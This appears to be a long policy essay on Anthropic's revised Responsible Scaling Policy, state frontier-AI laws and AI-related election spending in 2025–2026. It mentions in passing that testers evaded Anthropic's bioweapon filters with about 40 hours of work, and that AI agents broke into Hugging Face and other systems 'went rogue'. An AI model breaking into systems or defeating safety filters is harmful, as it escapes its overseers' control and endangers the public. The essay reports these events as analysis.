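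Critics thought RSPs would give officials too optimistic a picture. The policies left the hardest levels blank, and some versions let a company go ahead if a less careful rival was catching up. One critic pointed out that no company thinks of itself as the careless one, so they could all use this exception. Another worried that laws based on RSPs would let companies continue until somebody proved a model was dangerous, instead of requiring companies to prove it was safe. The same critic asked what the same effort could have achieved if it had gone into advocating something other than RSPs.

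The critics were predicting a form of crowding out, like the one Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found when companies made modest environmental promises.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its policy, which dropped the promise to pause. The original policy committed the company to stop training or delay releasing new models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The second version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, an exception quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

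The third version turns the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself now publishes a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. It must have outside experts review those reports only under certain conditions, which its models had not met in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same main parts.

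Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to provide the security that the highest levels required.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very costly pause, so there was enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the pressure led the company to make any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the same incentive.

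The change damaged Anthropic's reputation with some of the people who had taken the promise seriously. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 Hubinger had told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now replied that he had been describing the text, not predicting that it would never change. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to announce the change early, but he also thought breaking the promise would make it harder for companies and governments to trust such commitments.

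People who win a promise from a company also vouch for it, and they can lose credibility years later if the company withdraws it. Hubinger's original argument did not include this risk.

### Did the policies change the companies?

Anthropic's best example is the level 3 protections it switched on in May 2025, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have made these filters so hard to evade without something like the RSP. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for those teams to put the work off. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The policy also led to more work on preventing the theft of models, which may have taken attention away from more ordinary security.

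Habryka was less impressed, and guessed that anyone could get past the protections on almost any model with about ten hours of work. He cited an example, and one of the testers behind it replied that it had involved a chemical weapon, which the protections didn't cover at the time. The testers later found a method that worked for biology, but it took them about 40 hours, and Anthropic then fixed the weakness.

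Karnofsky and Anthropic are judging their own work here, and the company might have built some of these filters anyway to avoid a scandal. But Karnofsky describes specifically how the policy changed people's priorities, and he includes failures. The RSP probably made Anthropic do more when the goal was within reach, but Anthropic changed the policy when the goal looked out of reach.

### Did they make law easier to pass?

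Anthropic believes the principles behind RSPs helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 is the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. The Code is a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | Anthropic's policy before 2026 | SB 53 (large developers) | EU Code (companies that sign) |
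|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Published voluntarily | Must publish and follow it | Must follow it and give it to EU officials |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | Anthropic | The company | The company |
| Halt if safeguards fall short | Yes, with an exception if a rival went ahead | Only if the company's framework includes one | Yes, if the company judges the risk unacceptable |
| Reporting serious incidents to government | No | Within 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
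| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines are possible under the AI Act |

SB 53 and the Code closely resemble RSPs. Both require a company to explain which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Both also add duties. SB 53, for example, requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, so legislators didn't treat the companies' existing promises as a limit.

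But SB 53 lets companies decide how strict their frameworks are. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked what kind of law would have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitments, given that SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require companies to have safety frameworks and follow them. SB 53 doesn't seem to prevent this, because a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with such laws, so it could rewrite its RSP without changing that document.

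The same commenter pointed out that the EU Code goes further, because companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This if-then commitment, which is backed by law, counts against Habryka's claim that no company or country had signed up to such commitments, and against Karnofsky's view that regulation hadn't come close to requiring pauses. But a company that defines "acceptable" for itself may never have to stop.

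The resemblance doesn't prove that RSPs caused these laws. Governments have long required safety plans from nuclear plants and chemical factories, and might have required them from AI companies anyway. In 2024, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required written safety protocols among other things, even though the leading companies already had their own safety policies.

RSPs could plausibly have helped, though, by showing that safety practices were feasible. Karnofsky found that officials in policy discussions cared a great deal about whether a practice was feasible without slowing the industry down. Companies that already follow a practice can hardly argue that it is impossible. This would explain why SB 53 requires the kind of framework that companies were already publishing, but not a halt, which companies had promised and never had to carry out.

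That explanation partly supports both sides of the 2023 dispute. Hubinger and Christiano were probably right that voluntary policies would make some law easier to pass. Critics were right to worry that the resulting law would depend heavily on what companies chose to promise. Karnofsky had hoped that if political will was strong, governments would treat voluntary practice as a minimum and build on it. In 2026 he was disappointed by how little interest there was in regulation strict enough to keep the risks low.

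Hubinger, the best-known advocate of early wins, also became more pessimistic. In the discussion of the third version, Hubinger wrote that people should now give less weight to the original plan because it depended on RSPs turning into regulation, which had become "extremely unlikely". SB 53 was already in force, so Hubinger presumably meant regulation with much stricter requirements. The comment came several months before the summer's break-ins revived interest in federal bills, and it may turn out to be too pessimistic.

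### What else could the effort have achieved?

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka's main criticism is about the work that people didn't do. Around 2023, AI safety advocates had to choose between asking governments to slow AI down directly and asking for commitments that would apply only if models became dangerous. Habryka estimates that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went into the conditional approach, including into organisations that tested models for dangerous capabilities. He would have preferred more work on making companies liable for harm, limiting the construction of data centres, and telling politicians plainly that AI could cause human extinction. One commenter who disagreed with Habryka about RSPs in 2023 now thinks Habryka's view has held up better.

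A defender of RSPs replied that there had been almost no political support for slowing AI down, so the failure of the hopes behind RSPs gave even more reason to doubt campaigns for an immediate pause. Both SB 53 and the EU Code included significant elements of the RSP approach, while pause campaigns had made no progress. Habryka answered that support for strict rules takes years to build, and that it would have been surprising if many had passed by 2026.

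They also disagreed about how much effort RSPs had taken up. Testing models for dangerous capabilities began before RSPs and has other uses, so not all of that work should be attributed to them. Habryka first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic had been focused on the RSP, but later lowered the estimate to 15 to 20 percent. A METR employee said that only two or three of its current staff had held full-time technical AI safety jobs before joining. Another commenter named 14 people there who had long been part of the AI safety community, some of them in grantmaking or policy. Even an agreed headcount wouldn't establish how much lobbying these people would otherwise have done, because people who are good at testing models may not be good at lobbying.

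The bigger difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without RSPs. Direct campaigns might have failed, as SB 1047 did, and made enemies. They might also have changed what politicians considered realistic. A critic warned in 2023 that calling a moratorium unrealistic helps to make it so. If that is right, the RSP strategy partly caused the lack of political appetite that people now cite to defend it. In September 2026 Senator Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, but nobody can tell whether three more years of direct advocacy would have brought such a bill sooner or with more support.

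People also value the possible laws very differently. Suppose that RSPs raised the chance of a law like SB 53 by 20 percentage points, and that campaigning directly for a strict licensing law with the same effort would have raised its chance by 2 points. All else equal, the direct campaign would have been the better choice only if the strict law was worth more than ten times as much. Habryka believes that AI is already advancing too fast and judges regulation mainly by how much it slows AI down, so a law like SB 53 may be worth very little to him. Karnofsky expects gradual improvements in safeguards to reduce the risk, and would put the law's value much higher. They could therefore disagree about whether RSPs were a good use of those years even if they agreed on both probabilities.

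## AI laws that led to more and AI laws that were cut back

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, but the governor vetoed it a month later. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on the same subject, borrowing heavily from one another. Over roughly the same period, President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI, Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and the European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act. People who expect early wins to lead to more and people who expect backlash can both find support in these cases.

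### The vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, developers would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before training it. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor, and they would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards.

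If a model caused serious harm, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

Opposition grew as the bill advanced. The Senate first passed it in May by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. In late August the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16, and nine senators voted against the final version.

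Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought cost and computing power were poor guides to danger, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as harmful. He wrote that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". This is the same worry as crowding out, although Newsom used it to reject a strict measure.

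Newsom then asked three experts to study how the state should regulate these models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice.

### How SB 53 passed

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, while the experts were still working. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May, when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The experts published their final report in June. They recommended that companies disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, and they discussed whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. As a warning, they cited the tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer.

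Wiener then expanded the bill to follow the report. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 in September and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The link between the two bills is unusually well documented. Newsom commissioned the report because of the veto, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites the report in its findings. The California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), says the bill built on the report's recommendations and quotes all three experts in support. Newsom might have commissioned a report without SB 1047, but he would have had much less reason to.

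SB 53 requires far less than SB 1047 did. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models above the same computing threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. No board oversees the companies, and the state sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to lobbying by the tech industry, and the Assembly committee's analysis says the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so the maximum fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company above that threshold. They also took away the attorney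 general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, and barred cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risks from these developers.

In return, the bill's opponents became less united. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it outright, but the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet said they would drop their opposition if legislators made further changes. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, supported SB 53. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, without SB 1047's technical mandates.

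### What New York and Illinois borrowed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed was stricter than SB 53. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it protected whistleblowers who were employees or contractors.

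Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to SB 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the final law has no whistleblower provisions. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with California's 15 days.

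SB 53 therefore gave Hochul a milder text to copy. An early win in one state can limit how strict another state's law is, even when the two aren't required to match. But if California hadn't passed a law first, Hochul might have vetoed the stricter bill, so SB 53 may have saved part of the RAISE Act.

Illinois went further. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to anintent (2026), a website that cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says legislators based much of it on the California and New York laws. They used New York's 72-hour deadline, strengthened California's whistleblower rules, and added the annual independent audits that California had dropped.

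| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (final) | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Before training, with a shutdown plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
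| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors under Illinois's SB 315 will confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass every year. Even so, the audits give SB 315 a group of likely defenders, the auditors, that the other two laws lack.

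California returned to audits in September 2026, a year after cutting them from SB 53. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one new law sets criteria for independent organisations that assess AI, and another requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither appears to make developers hire an auditor, but the register would make it easier to enforce such a requirement later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the first law, *SB 813*, lists Fathom as the sponsor. Fathom hadn't sponsored either of Wiener's bills, although several AI safety organisations backed SB 813.

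Since SB 53 passed, other laws have added to its requirements. But all three state laws remain weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. None requires developers to be able to shut a model down or bars them from releasing one that is too dangerous.

### The people who came back

Some of the same people worked on several of these bills. Senator Scott Wiener worked on both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the advocacy groups Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, quotes Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the third sponsor of SB 1047. Calvin later became Encode's general counsel.

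Hubinger's argument implies that a visible failure reduces a group's influence. Supporters of SB 1047, the most prominent AI bill in the country, failed to get it enacted, but they had a new law within a year.

Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed, and that each state's law makes the next state's easier because governments are more comfortable following a precedent. She thinks the safety plans matter less than the regulatory capacity that states are building, which they could use quickly if Congress doesn't act. She also recommends trying many things at once, since advocates often can't tell beforehand which will work.

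Revanur knows these campaigns from the inside, but she also leads a group whose reputation depends on them. It is hard to show that SB 1047 had to fail. If advocates had proposed something like SB 53 in 2024, they might have passed it a year earlier.

Still, the influence lost through this failure, *l* in the model of a single campaign, was probably small. Both chambers had passed SB 1047 by large margins, which showed that the campaign could win votes in the legislature. Only the governor blocked the bill, and he explained his objections and set up a process for addressing them. A bill that died in committee without an explanation would have hurt its supporters' reputation more and taught them less.

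The rejection of SB 1047 may even have helped SB 53. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two years as unpaid counsellors for young offenders. After the students refused, half of them agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, compared with 17 percent of students who heard only the zoo request. Psychologists call this the "door in the face" technique. Similarly, SB 53 may have looked moderate to legislators and companies because they remembered SB 1047. The finding may not apply to legislation, though, because the students answered within minutes and had no lobbyists advising them.

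The defeat also hurt the coalition, which gave up most of SB 1047's requirements and then faced opponents who had practised their arguments. In both years the Senate's first vote was almost unanimous, but eight or nine members opposed the bill in the final vote, even though the second bill was much milder. Wiener added most of SB 53's duties after the Senate first voted on it, so some senators may have objected to those duties instead of changing their minds.

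Hubinger's condition therefore needs a qualification. A narrow defeat that reveals broad support can leave a group with as much influence as before, or more. That gives advocates some reason to propose an ambitious bill if they expect to lose narrowly and are prepared to return with a less ambitious one.

### An order, a state law and the EU's AI Act

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about the training and safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

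Later bills drew on Biden's order. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article about SB 1047, Wiener said the bill drew heavily on it. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase used in the order. So a policy win can supply text for later laws even after a new government has reversed it.

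Colorado's AI Act addressed a different danger, discrimination by AI systems that businesses use in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, despite written reservations. The act required both developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses also had to assess the systems' effects every year. Byte Back (2026) reports that critics immediately objected to the act's breadth, its burden on Colorado businesses and its unclear requirements.

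The act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and then replaced it. According to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026), sponsors introduced the replacement on 1 May, both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original act and its replacement.

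The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, companies must still disclose their use of AI in important decisions and keep records, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must finish writing rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay the law.

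The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Its broadest rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU technology laws intended to make European companies more competitive.

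PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the European Parliament and national governments agreed the following May to give high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 to comply, or until 2 August 2028 if they are safety components in products. The deal also gave companies until December 2026 to start watermarking AI-generated content. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026), six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

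Officials said the delay was necessary because the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready. Danish Standards, which helps produce such standards, gives the same reason in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. In a July 2025 open letter, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked the Commission for a two-year pause. Missing standards and pressure from business are both plausible explanations for the delay, and the lack of standards made the companies' case much easier to accept.

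The EU kept the act's basic approach of setting stricter rules for riskier uses, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, which describes the final text. Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026) lists the duties on developers of general-purpose models among those the Commission proposed to leave unchanged. These duties began in August 2025 and matter most for catastrophic risk. While amending the act, legislators also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent or depict child sexual abuse. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

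### What the lasting laws had in common

The table compares whom each law covered and how long companies had before its main duties took effect. If those duties were postponed, a second number shows the revised time.

| Law | Who had to comply | Months before the main duties began | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A few large AI developers | 3 | In force |
| RAISE Act | A few large AI developers | 12 | Due to start in January |
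| SB 315 | A few large AI developers | 6, or 18 for audits | Due to start in January |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers of those models | 12 | In force |
| EU high-risk rules | Developers and users in many industries | 24, then 40 | Postponed |
| Colorado AI Act | Developers and users in many industries | 20, then 25 | Replaced before it started |
| Biden's order | Federal agencies and a few AI developers | About 3 | Revoked |

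Broad laws did worse than narrow ones. Colorado's act gave thousands of ordinary businesses a reason to object, while SB 53 affects a handful of companies and added little to their costs. Some of those companies welcomed a law that would hold their competitors to the same practices. OpenAI, for example, supported both of California's auditing laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

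Long delays before a law takes effect also seem to put it at risk. Colorado and the EU gave companies about two years to prepare, which gave opponents the same two years to campaign against the laws. Companies that expected a postponement had reason to put off spending on compliance, so they had little stake in keeping the rules. The people the laws would have protected from unfair decisions couldn't yet point to anyone the laws had helped. Illinois's audits have the same weakness until 2028.

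But laws with long delays also tend to be broad and expensive, so the effect of delay is hard to separate from the effect of breadth and cost. The EU's general-purpose rules were narrower than its high-risk rules, started earlier, and had a finished code of practice to explain them. Any of these differences could explain why they survived.

Biden's order started quickly and required little of most companies, but it was easy to undo because a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. Opponents of Colorado's law, by contrast, had to get a new law through both chambers. A federal statute would have been much harder to repeal with a Congress as divided as the current one.

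Whether an AI law seems to have grown or shrunk also depends on the starting point of the comparison. SB 1047 and Colorado's act were both demanding measures, and both were replaced by laws mainly about disclosure. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before it could become law, so SB 53 looks like progress. Colorado's replacement looks like a defeat because Polis had signed the original act, which the legislature weakened two years later. Yet Colorado will still have more rules on automated decisions than it had in early 2024. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its opponents might have spent the next two years pushing legislators to weaken it.

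### Other reasons the laws fared differently

A change of government explains why Biden's order was revoked, but it does little to explain the cutbacks in Colorado and the EU. Polis was governor of Colorado throughout, and Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when the EU adopted the AI Act and when the Commission proposed the delay. Trump's return may have affected Colorado indirectly, though. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the state was probably responding to federal pressure, which included a task force to challenge state AI laws.

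That pressure can't be the whole explanation. Polis signed Colorado's replacement on 14 May 2026, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 later that month. Democrats controlled both states, and the same federal administration threatened to override both states' laws. But the laws were of different kinds. Illinois was regulating a few AI developers, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported the bill, according to Particle News.

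Copying between states probably explains part of the sequence from California to Illinois. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A legislature that copies a law saves drafting time, and companies find it cheaper to follow similar rules everywhere. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026), which gives developers another reason to apply the same practices nationwide.

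Copying is one way a win can lead to another, so it gives the compounding view some support. But copying doesn't require anyone to have gained a reputation for winning. Illinois legislators could have used California's text even if they had never heard of Encode. First laws also don't always spread. In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

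The state laws may also be similar because they share a source outside the legislatures. They use ideas that were already common in AI policy by 2024, including Biden's computing threshold and the safety frameworks that companies had published voluntarily, and legislators in several states could have been listening to the same experts. The laws would then look more dependent on one another than they were. However, Hochul's demand that the RAISE Act move closer to SB 53 is direct evidence that one law affected another.

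Growing alarm about AI had a clear effect by September 2026. When Newsom signed California's bill on organisations that assess AI, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, linked it to that week's warnings that AI posed "real threats to humanity" (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator McNerney's office). But SB 53 passed a year before these alarms, and Illinois passed SB 315 about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

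Later that September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a response to incidents of AI systems going rogue, and says it revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The incidents probably did more to change his mind than the advocates' record did, but he could reuse proposals from the bill.

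## Opposition money, the 2026 elections and the dispute over a federal deal

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without offering federal rules to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill.

The vote understates the moratorium's support. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Leicht also points out that the moratorium offered its critics nothing in return, so anyone worried about any harm from AI had a reason to oppose it.

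Supporters of preemption tried again that November, as Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) described. Republican leaders failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill, and in December President Trump signed the executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Did state wins provoke the opposition?

No state had a law on catastrophic risks from AI when the House passed the moratorium. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and New York's legislature had not yet voted on the RAISE Act. So a state safety win can't have provoked the moratorium. Colorado's law on discrimination and the hundreds of other AI bills in state legislatures are better explanations. The fight over SB 1047 may also have added to the industry's alarm, even though advocates lost.

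The industry's election spending is easier to link to a win. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, launched in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate vote. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) The vote had shown AI investors that they couldn't rely on Congress to override state laws. But they might have spent heavily in 2026 even if the moratorium had passed, because they had a successful model to copy in the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in the 2024 elections, punishing candidates who wanted strict rules and rewarding friendly ones from both parties.

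The clearest response to a state win was Leading the Future's decision to make Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, its top target. Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, both announced in October 2025 that they were running for the House, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

### Two networks of AI money

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

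Public First, a network launched a few months later to counter it, campaigns for stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, although Sledge reports that the company's terms don't allow the money to be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

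Two smaller pro-regulation groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent mainly to oppose candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together.

By Gage's count, AI super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, with $44.4 million coming from groups that wanted more regulation and $27.9 million from groups that wanted less. In the autumn of 2025, Leicht had predicted that safety advocates couldn't match the industry's money at any realistic ratio. But they spent about 60 percent more than the industry's groups, partly because Leading the Future left more than $20 million unspent.

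### The race in New York's 12th district

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for an open seat in Manhattan. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, or 42 percent of their spending on primaries that year. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at about $15 million for Bores and $8.1 million against. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

Lasher's win was a poor result for people who oppose AI regulation. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million, but the result was to replace one supporter of the RAISE Act with another. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in the autumn he called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI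 companies.

The spending may not have changed who won. Leicht describes Lasher as the presumptive nominee from the start. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, in a passage Encode AI reposted. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Calvin and Bores both have an interest in saying the attacks helped, and about $15 million of friendly advertising would have made almost any candidate better known. Public First also spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and lost, so the race is poor evidence that money decides elections for either side.

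Super PACs also spend money to deter other politicians. A legislator considering a strict AI bill might see the spending against Bores and choose another subject. Leicht reported in the summer that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand on AI, and that some candidates refused to discuss it to keep their race from becoming a battle between the two networks. If that reluctance had lasted, Leading the Future could have got what it wanted from Bores's race despite having little effect on it.

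### The November results

Deterrence seems to have weakened by the autumn. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. Gage reports that they flipped more than 40 House seats, and *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

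Leading the Future had spent little on close races. Its largest general election expense was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future also backed Republicans in close House races in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost.

Public First's record looks much better, but mainly because it backed more Democrats. The table counts the general election results that Gage names for each network, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

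| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

Party predicts the results far better than AI policy does. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. In one Florida district the networks took opposite sides, and the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. However, these are only 13 candidates, and one of them, Wiener, was running against another Democrat.

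The same problem affects the most impressive record of the election. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Adding the two groups' tallies gives 11 because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Republicans were losing almost everywhere, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

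White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the $250 million came from the crypto industry, so the figures are better evidence about crypto money than about AI money.

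Local votes on data centres show more clearly what voters thought about AI, because people were voting directly on the issue. They voted against the industry on 40 of 41 measures across ten states, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Some of these places usually vote heavily Republican, so a swing to the Democrats can't easily explain the results.

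These votes probably overstate national opposition, since people are more likely to organise a ballot measure where opposition is already strong. Data centres also raise worries about electricity bills, water and noise, which have little to do with whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon. A voter could support a ban in their own town and have no opinion about audits of frontier developers.

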